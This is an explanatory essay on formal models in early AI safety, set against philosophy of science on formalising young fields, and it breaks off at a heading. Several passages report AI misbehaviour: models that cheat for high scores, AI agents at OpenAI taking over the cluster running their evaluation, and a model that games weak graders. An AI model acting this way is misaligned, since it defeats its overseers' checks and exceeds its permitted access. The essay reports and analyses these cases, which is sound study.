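# Formal mathematical models in early AI safety research

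## What a formal model is, and what made AI safety an early-stage field

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, especially systems more capable than today's. Much of its early literature is mathematical. Before anyone had built a machine that could hold an open-ended conversation or write working software, researchers defined ideal reasoners and games between a person and a robot, and proved theorems about them. These reasoners and games are formal models. A formal model is a mathematical description of a system or situation, with stated assumptions from which one can prove conclusions. People still disagree about whether this work was useful or premature, and a small example of a formal model makes the disagreement easier to follow.

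Suppose a program has written a repair for a faulty website and can either install it immediately or test it first. Assume the following.

- The repair is sound with probability *p* and faulty with probability 1 − *p*.
- Installing a sound repair earns 10 points. Installing a faulty one loses 30.
- Testing costs 2 points and always reveals a fault. The program then throws the faulty repair away, at no further cost.

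The expected utility of an action is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Installing at once has an expected utility of 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*), and testing first has an expected utility of 10*p* − 2. The term 10*p* appears in both and cancels, so testing is better exactly when 30(1 − *p*) is greater than 2, or when the chance of a fault is above 1 in 15. This is a small theorem, so anyone who accepts the assumptions has to accept the conclusion. A less obvious result is that the value of a sound repair makes no difference to whether one should test.

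The program here is an agent, which in this literature means anything that selects among actions, whether or not it has a mind. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each situation, such as "test whenever the chance of a fault is above 1 in 15". The points are its reward function, the numerical score that defines success. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

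The infallible test is an idealisation, an assumption that the modeller knows is false of real systems but makes to prove something. Some idealisations are harmless, but this one can change which action is better. If the repair is sound with probability 0.9, testing first has an expected utility of 7 and installing at once has 6. If the test misses half of all faulty repairs, testing first drops to 5.5, and installing at once becomes the better action. The model also assumes that the program knows *p*, which may be even further from the truth.

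Most decisions come in sequences, and the standard model for those is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. In the repair problem the states could be "untested", "passed", "failed" and "finished". The agent's objective is the expected total of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward *t* steps away counts for γ*ᵗ* of its value. One finds the best policy by working backwards. "Passed" is worth 10, because installing is then safe, and "failed" is worth 0, so testing from "untested" is worth −2 + 10γ*p*. With γ equal to 1 this is the earlier answer. With γ below 1 the value of a sound repair no longer cancels,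 so the earlier, slightly surprising result depended on an unstated assumption that delay does not reduce a reward's value.

### Four jobs for a model

Researchers want at least four different things from models like this one, and some of the disagreement over early AI safety comes from judging a model by a purpose its makers didn't intend.

One use of a formal model is to make a vague concept, such as caution, exact. In the repair model, a program is cautious if it tests whenever the expected loss from a fault exceeds the cost of the test. This may be a poor definition, because a program that keeps installing untested repairs counts as cautious if faults are rare enough. But a critic can point to where the definition goes wrong, which is hard to do with the everyday word.

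Researchers also use formal models to prove that something is possible or impossible. For example, when *p* is 0.9 and the test is infallible, no policy can earn more than 7 points on average. A single example is enough to prove that something is possible, while a proof of impossibility has to cover every case. Idealisation can help here, because if an agent with unlimited computing power cannot do a task, a weaker agent cannot do it either.

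People also use models to predict what real systems will do. The theorem doesn't establish whether an actual coding program tests its repairs when the chance of a fault is above 1 in 15, so that has to be checked by observing the program. It might test every time, because programmers in the text it learned from usually did, or it might never test, because nothing in its training rewarded testing. A model with false assumptions may still predict well if the errors have little effect on the quantity being predicted.

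The most demanding use of a formal model is to guarantee a property of an existing system. Guaranteeing that a particular program on a particular machine will rarely break the website requires every assumption to hold for that system, or to fail only by an amount with a known bound. A weaker variant is the asymptotic guarantee, which Resolution, a research organisation founded in 2026, describes as assurance that a training procedure converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Such a proof may not specify how large they must be.

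A model can do one of these jobs well and another badly. If no real program followed the 1-in-15 rule, the repair model would fail as a prediction but work just as well as a definition. Similarly, an economist can use expected utility to define consistent choice while admitting that shoppers do not choose that way. It is a serious mistake to treat a good definition as a forecast, or a proof about an idealised agent as a guarantee about a product.

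### Alignment, oversight and how language models learn

Suppose the person who assigned the points in the repair problem forgot to subtract any for wiping the customer records. The website's owner might then hate the policy with the highest score. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people actually want, even when something else would score higher. Oversight means people checking and correcting a system's work. It gets difficult when the work is beyond the checker's ability, as when a reviewer has to grade a proof he cannot follow. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people, with the help of AI, judge work they could not judge alone.

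Most alignment research now concerns language models. Developers train these models rather than writing a policy or a list of payoffs into them. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A training algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The resulting model continues text well but doesn't reliably follow instructions.

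Developers next collect human feedback by asking people to compare pairs of answers, and train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer. This network's output is the reward for reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error towards higher reward. Developers also use automatic rewards, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

All of this can be described as a Markov decision process, in which the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, the network is the policy and the predicted preference is the reward. The program in the repair model calculates expected utilities from the payoffs and acts on the result. By contrast, the reward in training only determines how the algorithm changes the numbers, and nothing in the procedure requires the finished network to represent the reward or aim at it. We therefore cannot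 tell from the training set-up what the network aims at, if anything. One reading of the evidence, given in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), is that present methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. In it, Rob Wiblin introduces lectures by Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

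### Kuhn's pre-paradigm stage

An early-stage field lacks agreed concepts, measurements or methods. Alignment researchers usually call such a field "pre-paradigmatic", a term that goes back to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean a scientific achievement new enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches, and open enough to leave them many problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* was one. Before Newton, one school took light to be particles that bodies give off, another took it to be a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third explained it partly by something the eye emits. Each school emphasised its favourite observations and treated the rest as problems to resolve later. Every author had to start again from the foundations, and wrote as much for the other schools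 as about light.

Research on electricity in the early eighteenth century was in a similar state. Some experimenters took attraction and the generation of charge by friction as basic, and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. Still others started from conduction and pictured a fluid running through bodies, but they had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Only the work of Benjamin Franklin and his immediate successors explained nearly all the effects about equally well. Kuhn insists that the earlier experimenters were scientists and that their way of working could lead to real discoveries, but their results did not form a common body of knowledge.

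According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the stage ends when one school's solution to problems the schools share is impressive enough to win over the other schools' members. Researchers then use the solution as an example to copy. It suggests new puzzles and ways to approach them, and gives researchers a standard for judging one another's answers.

Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations, describes alignment as pre-paradigmatic in its short definition *Pre-paradigmatic*. It uses the term in the usual sense, meaning that researchers agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems but have no generally accepted concepts, theories or methods for making progress on them. Much of the group's own research is therefore a search for definitions. In a settled field such as complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, a trained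 reader can usually tell what sort of result a paper contains and why it matters, whoever wrote it. Readers of alignment papers have often needed to know the author's school first. By the early 2020s, these schools disagreed about what the problem was as well as how to solve it. One modelled a person and a machine as partners in a game in which only the person knows the goal. Another wanted a mathematical theory of agency before anything else, and a third took existing machine learning as given and looked for ways to make it safe.

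Early AI safety researchers were writing about machines that nobody had built, so unlike the electricians, who could rub a glass tube and watch what happened, they had no experiments that could favour one school over another. That is no longer quite true. In 2026, as Christiano and Wiblin recount, AI agents under test at OpenAI took over the computing cluster that was running their evaluation. But the schools disagree about how much can be learned from present systems about far more capable ones.

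Some alignment researchers think the field should not rush to adopt a paradigm, even if lacking one is a handicap. A paradigm about a single abstraction, such as agency, might take decades to mature, and the first paradigm in a science has seldom suited the questions that later ones treat as fundamental. A paradigm that defined the problem itself, by settling what counts as an AI and what counts as good behaviour, would give everybody a clear target immediately, but quite possibly the wrong one. For example, a field that settled on the repair model would produce excellent work on when to test but none on who chose the points.

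It is unclear whether anyone has seriously proposed such a decree, and if Kuhn is right, nobody could issue one, because agreement follows a striking success. But funders and employers can narrow a field without waiting for a success, so the worry remains even if nobody has proposed a decree. Kuhn's account is also probably a limited guide to alignment, because his evidence comes from historical cases, mostly in the physical sciences, and alignment is largely an engineering problem. Engineers often use several incompatible methods at once, and nobody takes that as a sign of immaturity.

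### From hypothetical agents to trained networks, and the return of theory

Until about 2016, formal work on hypothetical agents was so prominent that many people took it for the whole of AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was at the centre of this research through its work on agent foundations, the search for mathematical definitions of reasoning, goals and agency. Then trained networks improved quickly, and language models in particular gave researchers systems they could question, retrain and observe misbehaving. Experiments became the main approach, especially inside the companies that build the models. Resolution, whose founders want more theory and so are not neutral, holds that safety research at these companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. If so, experimental work has narrowed the field in the way some researchers feared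 a premature theory would.

Well-funded theory returned in 2025 and 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute opened a fund of over £15 million with UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). OpenAI, which added about £5.6 million, later put the total above £27 million and listed complexity theory, game theory and cryptography among the subjects, though the fund also pays for experimental work. Another British agency, ARIA, had already announced the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, which Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares with the fund. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes the largest private commitment, of which $52 million is conditional on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, also supplied the first $10 million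 for the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (Hemmadi, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, 2026). Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, founded that institute with Andrew Critch of Berkeley, and Jackson's *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* gives January as the start of its first research semester. Much of the revival thus depends on one funder's judgement, and some of the people it pays have modest hopes for their work. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* says the team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, arrives soon.

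## What philosophers of science say about formalising a young science

Physics, genetics and economics were once young fields, and psychology arguably still is. Researchers in each have disagreed about when to start writing equations. Some wanted exact definitions and provable claims as early as possible. Others thought mathematics would fix the wrong concepts in place, or lead people away from what they were trying to explain.

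### Making concepts exact

Patrick Suppes, a Stanford philosopher who also built mathematical models of learning, made one of the most confident cases for formalising in *The Desirability of Formalization in Science* (1968). To him, formalising meant stating a theory's concepts and assumptions in set theory, the common language of modern mathematics. He thought this makes concepts explicit, gives different sciences a shared vocabulary and removes features that are only accidents of how people first thought about a subject. It also gives opponents something objective to check. A theorist who states every assumption at the start cannot quietly add another when a prediction fails, and other people can work out which assumptions the theory could do without.

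Probability was one of Suppes's examples. Before 1933, there was confusion about matters as basic as what kinds of things have probabilities. Andrey Kolmogorov then published a short list of axioms, such as that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up, and mathematicians accepted them almost at once. The axioms didn't settle what probability is, because things other than probabilities also obey them, such as the share of a field that each patch covers. Suppes granted that some interpretations of the axioms match nobody's intuitions, but he thought the axioms had raised the level of the discussion.

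He also thought that formalising stops people from making careless claims about what is impossible. The physicist Norman Campbell had claimed that we cannot build a temperature scale directly from qualitative observations, because temperatures do not add. Two volumes of gas at the same temperature do not combine into one that is twice as hot. Suppes replied that a scale doesn't need addition. If we can judge whether *a* differs from *b* by as much as *c* differs from *d*, and these judgements obey a few simple axioms, we can construct a scale that is fixed except for its unit and zero point, which is how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ. Campbell had never tried to prove his claim, and in a formalised subject nobody would have taken it seriously without a proof.

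A correct proof can fail to support the conclusion drawn from it. Three critics of behaviourist psychology argued that learned associations cannot explain language. As evidence, they pointed out that a machine with a fixed, finite number of internal states cannot generate every string whose second half mirrors the first, such as *abba*, without also generating some that break this rule. Suppes accepted the mathematics but thought it had little to do with how anyone learns or uses a language. Real speakers have finite memories and produce sentences of limited length, so a limit that appears only when strings can be arbitrarily long may never affect them.

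Suppes ended with a stronger claim, that formalising is the only general way to resolve conceptual disputes in science and is therefore necessary. His best evidence is probably quantum mechanics, which in the 1920s had one version based on continuous waves and another based on matrices (arrays of numbers). A proof that both describe the same mathematical structure made the choice between them largely pointless. But physicists had worked out both versions before anyone proved this. As he says himself, none of the historically important twentieth-century papers on relativity or quantum mechanics had a clearly formalised style, and probability theory was almost three centuries old when Kolmogorov wrote his axioms. Franklin's work on electricity, one of Kuhn's cases, won over rival schools without any axioms. In a later paper, *Heuristics and the Axiomatic Method*, Suppes acknowledged that not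 everyone agrees that the axiomatic method is always appropriate or useful. His arguments are good reasons to formalise a science at some point, but weaker reasons to start by formalising it.

An exact concept can also be a bad one. Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, used the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one that does its work better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists four things he wanted from the replacement:

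- It should be exact, which usually means that it belongs to a clearly defined language or theory.
- It should be similar enough to the old concept to serve the same purpose.
- It should be fruitful, for example by helping people to state laws or to connect the subject with established theories.
- It should be simple, if the other three conditions leave a choice.

These are matters of degree, and they can conflict. Biologists who stopped counting whales as fish gave up some similarity to the everyday concept to get a more fruitful one. Carnap also noticed that sciences often move from a yes-or-no concept ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer than") and then to a numerical measure (temperature). He thought this typical but not inevitable, and he allowed that some psychological concepts may have no good numerical version.

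His work on confirmation shows what a successful explication can do. Two rules about confirmation seem obvious, but together they lead to the absurd result that any observation confirms any hypothesis. The first rule is that an observation confirms any claim that predicts it. The second is that whatever confirms a claim also confirms everything that follows from the claim. Suppose a coin has landed heads, and consider the claim "the coin landed heads and it will rain in Lima tomorrow". The claim predicts heads, so heads confirms it. Rain in Lima follows from the claim, so heads also confirms that it will rain in Lima. The same argument works for any other observation and hypothesis.

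Carnap answered that "confirms" has two meanings. An observation can make a hypothesis probable, by lifting its probability above some threshold, or it can make the hypothesis more probable than before. If the coin is fair and the chance of rain is 0.1, seeing heads raises the probability of "heads and rain" from 0.05 to 0.1, but the probability of rain stays at 0.1. The rule about predictions holds if "confirms" means "makes more probable", and the rule about consequences holds if it means "makes probable". Neither meaning makes both rules true, so the argument fails.

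The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject. Carnap replied that many traditional problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so it may be no loss if the original problem disappears. This seems right for confirmation, where the paradox came from confusing two ideas. Carnap's reply is less convincing when people have practical reasons to care about the original concept. If a doctor defines pain as activity in certain nerves, the definition is exact, but stopping that activity doesn't cure a patient who still hurts.

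### What a false model can teach

Nearly every formal model is false in some respect. Wimsatt argues in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories* that models are often useful because they are false. It matters most that researchers can trace a model's errors to particular assumptions, because they can then repair those assumptions and keep the rest. When they can't, they may do better to try a different model.

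His main example is the work on fruit flies that Thomas Hunt Morgan's group did in the 1910s. The group supposed that genes lie in a line along a chromosome, and that paired chromosomes sometimes cross over and swap segments. Crossing over should then separate distant genes more often than close ones. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant treated the frequency of separation as a distance and drew a map. If gene B lies between A and C, the frequency for A and C should equal the frequency for A and B plus the frequency for B and C. It usually did, but over long distances it fell slightly short. The group could also explain the shortfall, because two crossovers between A and C put the genes back together, and a breeder who looks only at A and C in the offspring misses both.

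In 1919 J. B. S. Haldane calculated how large this shortfall should be if crossovers occur independently of one another. If *D* is the expected number of crossovers between two genes, the frequency of separation is

*R* = ½(1 − e^(−2*D*)).

For genes 0.05 apart the formula gives 0.048, almost the distance itself, and for genes 0.234 apart it gives 0.187. But in Hermann Muller's fly data, the shortfall became noticeable only at about 0.234. Crossovers are therefore not independent. One crossover makes another nearby less likely, which geneticists call interference. Wimsatt uses the formula, which leaves out interference, to estimate how far interference extends. He compares the distance at which the formula noticeably departs from a straight line, about 0.05, with the distance at which Muller's data do, and estimates a range of roughly 0.18 or 0.19.

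This worked because Morgan's group could breed large numbers of flies and count the offspring. Without such data, researchers could have written the same formula and never discovered that the assumption of independence was wrong. The example supports using false models in a young science, but only where researchers can find out how the models fail.

### Psychology's theory crisis

Psychologists are now arguing about how early to formalise. After many published findings failed to replicate, some concluded that better statistics would not be enough, because their theories were too weak to imply definite predictions. Oude Maatman (2025), in *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, explains how such theories survive failed predictions. An experiment tests the theory together with many other assumptions, such as that the questionnaire measures what it should and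 that nothing unexpected disturbed the participants. When the prediction fails, the researcher can blame one of these assumptions and keep the theory.

In *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*, Guest and Martin want psychologists to write their theories as equations and then as working programs. In their example, a pizzeria offers two 12-inch pizzas for the price of one 18-inch pizza, and the customer wants as much food as possible. The model treats each pizza as a circle, and the better choice is the one with the larger total area. The two smaller pizzas have a total area of 2 × π × 6², or about 226 square inches, while the larger one has an area of π × 9², or about 254, so the single pizza is more food even though two sound like more. When somebody posted this comparison on Twitter, many people reacted with surprise or disbelief. They agreed about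 the model and had presumably all learned the formula at school, but they weren't using it to compare the pizzas.

Guest and Martin distinguish a verbal description, a specification in mathematics and an implementation in code. Work at one stage can improve another. In their example, which compares pizza orders by area, they noticed while writing the code that adding up the areas pizza by pizza would also let them compare orders with mixed sizes. They changed the equation to do this but kept the verbal description. They recommend that research as a whole follow a similar order, from theory through specification and implementation to a hypothesis and then to data. If the data contradict the hypothesis, they think the scientist should go back and ask what was wrong with the theory instead of inventing a new hypothesis that fits.

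The model could be wrong about what the customer wants. Two small pizzas have about 75 inches of crust and the large one about 57, so anyone who mainly likes crust should order the two small ones. Guest and Martin count this in favour of modelling, because a critic can see the decision rule and replace it. That seems right, but pizza is an easy case because everyone agrees what area is and how to measure it. Oude Maatman gives the example of stress, which might mean a state of the body, a feeling or both. Whether a person's level of the hormone cortisol is a good measure of stress depends on which of these the researcher means, and writing an equation with a variable called "stress" doesn't settle that.

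Eronen and Bringmann (2021) give a similar reply in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, arguing that good psychological theories are rare because they are extremely difficult to develop. Psychology has relatively few robust phenomena, meaning effects that appear reliably enough to rule theories out. It is also uncertain whether its concepts refer to anything real and whether its instruments measure them, and causes are hard to establish. On this view, a psychologist who formalises too soon risks producing an exact theory of something that does not exist.

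Oude Maatman goes further and says formal modelling is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve the crisis. Formalising a weak theory does not automatically make it stronger, and many theories can predict the same result. A successful prediction that two quantities rise together rules out few rival theories. A more precise prediction would rule out many more, but only if the measurements are valid, which researchers have to establish by verbal argument. He thinks modelling could make the crisis worse if psychologists substitute it for such argument, though he accepts it as a useful aid to thinking.

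On the other side, in *Invisible Hands and Fine Calipers*, Robinaugh, Haslbeck and colleagues (2021) propose formal theory as a set of tools for constructing theories, not just for stating finished ones. If they are right, waiting for a good verbal theory may mean doing the hardest part, constructing the theory, without the best tools. They and others later built a formal model of panic disorder, in which bodily arousal and the perception of threat can reinforce each other. In *Advancing the network theory of mental disorders*, Robinaugh, Haslbeck and colleagues (2024) used the model's limitations to set a research agenda, with more rigorous descriptive research among its main items. The critics also want such research, but these researchers found out which descriptions were missing by trying to write the model.

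The two sides may therefore disagree less about what psychology needs than about what should come first. *Anatomy of a Psychological Theory* (Grahek et al., 2021) recommends both computational modelling and construct validation, which means checking that a measure captures the intended concept. The evidence is still mostly arguments and worked examples. Nobody seems to have compared areas of psychology that formalised early with similar areas that waited.

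### What formalising can cost

What researchers leave out of their models can shape a young science for a long time. Richard Levins, a population biologist, argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that no manageable model can maximise generality, realism and precision all at once. Some fishery biologists gave up generality to make precise predictions about particular stocks. Levins usually preferred to give up precision, using models that predict whether a quantity will rise or fall but not by how much. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. Their predator-prey equations ignored time lags and crowding, in the hope that these omissions would matter as little as friction often does in mechanics. Physicists had good evidence about when they could ignore friction, but researchers in a young science don't yet know which omissions are small.

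Levins's remedy was to build several models with different false assumptions and trust the results they have in common. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the models may agree only because they share a false assumption. This is probably a bigger problem in a small field, where researchers often start from one another's models.

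Paul Krugman described a different drawback in *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics* (1994). In the 1940s Paul Rosenstein-Rodan had argued that a country can stay poor because no modern factory is profitable unless others open at the same time. Workers in a new shoe factory will spend only a little of their wages on shoes, so the factory can't rely on them to buy its output. If many different factories open together, their workers can buy one another's goods. The argument depends on economies of scale, since otherwise the shoe factory could start small. But economies of scale tend to produce large firms with power over prices, and economists did not then have a manageable model of a whole economy with such firms. As the profession came to expect formal models, Krugman says, the idea dropped out of mainstream economics. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny brought it back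 with a simple model in 1989.

Krugman compared this to the history of European maps of Africa. Early mapmakers filled the interior with travellers' reports, some accurate and some fanciful. Later mapmakers had stricter standards, so their coastlines became more accurate while the interior became emptier, until explorers filled it in again. He still defended formal models, and thought some of the early development economists had been wrong to resist simplifying. The idea returned in a clearer form, but only after about thirty years out of favour, when poor countries needed good advice.

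An economist quoted in Pollock's *Formalization in Economics* suggests reducing this risk by working out "appreciative" theory (an informal account of causes that stays close to the facts) reasonably well before formalising it. Otherwise, little keeps the models tied to real phenomena. The economist accepts that formalising can then help find gaps in the informal argument. This is good advice for a field with plenty of facts, but it doesn't help much in one with hardly any.

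In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), Paul Romer criticised mathematics that is only loosely connected to the words around it. In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, the variable called "capital" refers to machines and buildings that people can observe and count. What Romer calls mathiness looks similar on the page, but its words and symbols are not firmly linked, so an author can prove something about a symbol and then draw a conclusion about the world that doesn't follow. Checking a difficult paper takes a long time, and readers who have wasted that time too often may stop taking any mathematical theory seriously. Careful theorists then have less reason to do the work. Romer took his examples from a dispute in which he was on one side, so one shouldn't simply accept his verdicts on particular papers. But the mistake he describes is easy to make. For example, an author might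 prove a theorem about a variable called "trust" and wrongly assume that it applies to trust between people.

### How physicists learned to measure temperature

If valid measurements have to come before theory, it is hard to see how any science gets started, because people usually need some theory to tell whether a measurement is valid. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, examines how physicists dealt with this problem. To put numbers on a thermometer, they needed something that always happens at the same temperature, such as the boiling of water, but they needed a thermometer to know that water always boils at the same temperature.

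People first judged temperature by touch. In the seventeenth century, experimenters built thermoscopes, tubes in which a fluid moved as it got hotter but which had no meaningful scale. They had reason to trust these because the readings roughly agreed with what people felt. They could then use the thermoscopes to correct touch. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water, but a thermoscope gives one reading. Thermoscopes also helped experimenters choose better fixed points. With later, improved instruments, they found that the boiling point of water varies with air pressure and even with the vessel, and that the temperature of the steam above the water is steadier.

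A numerical scale raised a further difficulty, because dividing the tube into a hundred equal parts assumes that the fluid expands evenly. If a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer agree at 0 and 100, the alcohol one reads only about 44 when the mercury one reads 50. Nobody could check which was right without already knowing the temperature. In the 1840s Victor Regnault made progress without answering that question by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, since an object can't have two temperatures at once. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature theoretically in terms of heat and work, and physicists used his theory to correct the air thermometer.

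Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Researchers start from a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original. Both sides in psychology can learn from this. Oude Maatman notes that Eronen and his colleagues want careful verbal definitions to start such a process. A modeller could reply that a rough model might start it just as well. But researchers have to be able to correct the model against some measurement, however crude. Nobody could have measured how hot the soup was with Thomson's definition alone. The history of the thermometer is also a success story that took more than two centuries, and other sciences may have gone through the same process without improving anything.

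### Five questions for an early model

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about a formal model in an early-stage field. How much each question matters depends on the model's purpose.

1. Does it expose hidden assumptions? Writing down the pizza model can show someone that he was counting pizzas when he meant to compare areas. A model that only puts its author's existing opinion into symbols has not achieved this.

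2. Does it forbid anything observable? William Castle, a critic of Morgan's group, proposed that genes form a three-dimensional figure and built a model of it from wire. Muller applied Castle's rules to six genes and found that they implied a separation frequency of 49.3% for the most distant pair, whereas his flies showed 41.6%. Castle was wrong, but his model was definite enough for someone to show it. A definition or an impossibility proof need not predict anything, so this question applies mainly when people use the model to say what real systems will do.

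3. Does its conclusion survive weaker idealisations? One can replace an extreme assumption with a milder one and see whether the result still holds, at least approximately. Orzack and Sober's objection means that one should also vary the assumptions that all the existing models share.

4. Do failures change it? The mismatch between Haldane's formula and the flies pointed to interference. If researchers respond to every failure by blaming the measurements, the model isn't teaching them anything. In a field with no measurements at all, a counterexample or a failed proof may have to do this job.

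5. What attention does it displace? This is the hardest question to answer, because nobody can see the work that researchers would otherwise have done. It helps to look for ideas that people once took seriously and then dropped only because they couldn't model them, as economists did with Rosenstein-Rodan's factories.

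## The argument for doing the mathematics first

Some early AI safety researchers took the lack of anything to measure as a reason to start on the mathematics early. The machines they worried about didn't exist, so they couldn't improve their ideas through measurement, as physicists had done with temperature. The researchers' argument has four premises.

1. The dangerous systems will differ in kind from any that researchers can test beforehand.
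2. The first serious failure of such a system may be irreversible.
3. Ideal or limiting cases, such as a reasoner with unlimited computing power, tell us something about real powerful systems.
4. Researchers can make the relevant concepts exact before the systems exist.

Therefore, formal work should start early.

If nobody can test the dangerous systems safely or get a second attempt, trial and error won't be enough. The other two premises, about ideal cases and exact concepts, explain why mathematics might help instead. Few people hold all four premises with equal confidence, and the objections to each are quite different.

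### Systems that nobody can test yet

Nate Soares set out much of MIRI's argument for doing the mathematics first in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). He accepted that trial and error had led to many useful applications of neural networks, but he thought people would have to understand a machine smarter than themselves before they let it act in the world. His example was a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation would have missed this, because it would have included only the features of the board that Bird and Layzell thought relevant.

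The example shows that a search can find solutions its designers did not foresee. But Bird and Layzell learned this from an inexpensive experiment on a very weak system, so it is also some evidence that we can learn about stronger systems by studying weak ones.

Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution, gave a newer version of the premise in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He expects a sudden shift as AI passes from human ability to well beyond it, because people will no longer understand the behaviour they are rewarding. All present data come from before the shift. He compares this to training a Go program against an opponent of fixed strength. The program soon learns bad habits that beat that opponent but lose badly to a strong player. A person grading the work of a much more capable AI is in the position of the weak opponent, so the AI may stop improving at the work and improve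 only at getting high grades.

Irving wants researchers to "buy the future", meaning to find a way to study superintelligent AI before it arrives. AI companies do this by experimenting on the most capable models they can train, but those models are not yet superintelligent. Researchers can also design small experiments that reproduce an obstacle they expect later, or write down a mathematical model. For example, they can assume an AI has certain superhuman heuristics and ask whether a method of scalable oversight would still work. Irving says that nobody can currently prove this for any method in use, even in a toy setting. He also thinks present experiments clearly miss the relevant case, because models that debate each other stop reasoning coherently after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours and a superintelligent system presumably could too.

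Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, already disagreed in 2018 or 2019. As Irving remembers it, Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to generalise to good behaviour as it grew. Irving is less trusting, partly because of Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022. It was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions. After his team also trained it on poetry, it still behaved well on factual questions but would write horribly racist poems. When his interviewer suggested that more capable models generalise better, Irving agreed that they might, but complained that Claude Fable had just mistaken a question about his rental contract for a cyberattack. These anecdotes show that generalisation can fail, but not that it will fail at the boundary Irving worries about.

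A broader objection is that safety and capability have to develop together, because people learn a lot about what can go wrong from even a primitive prototype. MIRI's leaders rejected this in 2015. *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still calls the argument an excuse for starting AI companies. But the same page grants that models now show enough unexplained behaviour to keep researchers busy for decades, and that studying them could teach us how intelligence works more generally. This is a significant concession, because models that can teach us about intelligence in general can't be entirely different in kind from later ones.

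Alex Altair (2025) says in *Agent foundations* that he can't usefully experiment on existing models because they don't display powerful agency, the phenomenon he is trying to understand. One commenter replied that people and language models are both agents to some degree, and that if a theory of agency explains nothing about either, there is little reason to trust it about future machines. Other critics asked for testable predictions about current systems and had not seen any.

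Altair also notes that nuclear physicists got the first chain reactions mostly right on the first try. This is a good test of the premise, because a chain reaction does change in kind at a threshold. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If *k* is below 1, a single neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, counting itself, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. When *k* reaches 1, the total has no limit. Before Enrico Fermi's group started the first reactor in 1942, it built many smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain a reaction, and used them to work out how large the real one had to be. The small piles were informative even without the dangerous phenomenon, because the physicists knew from theory what to measure. Agent foundations doesn't yet have anything like *k*. This is a good reason to look for one, but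 existing systems seem as sensible a place to look as any.

### Failures that nobody can undo

A difference in kind would matter much less if people could recover from their mistakes. Suppose each new machine design has a 10% chance of working. A team that can make ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and in practice it should do better because it learns from each failure. A team whose first failure ends the project has a 10% chance.

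The usual reply is that AI systems will fail in many small ways before one fails irreversibly. When agents at OpenAI took over the cluster running their evaluation, researchers could study a serious failure that had not caused a catastrophe. If dangerous behaviour appears gradually, developers may be able to correct it as they go.

Irving doubts that they can rely on this. If a slightly misaligned model cheats on small tasks and later becomes capable of carrying out a large, harmful plan, he sees no strong argument that it would start behaving well then. He also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which a model close enough to good behaviour helps supervise its own training and so moves closer still. He thinks either could happen, depending on the training method and how close to good behaviour the model starts.

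Irreversibility is a reason to do more work before the dangerous system exists, but that work could be experiments on weaker systems rather than mathematics. It is also a reason to delay the system or not build it. Irving himself wants AI development to slow down now, and Yudkowsky and Soares's site recommends abandoning present methods altogether. Irreversibility favours mathematics only to the extent that results from experiments on weaker systems don't apply to stronger ones, which depends largely on whether the dangerous systems will be different in kind.

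### What ideal cases can teach

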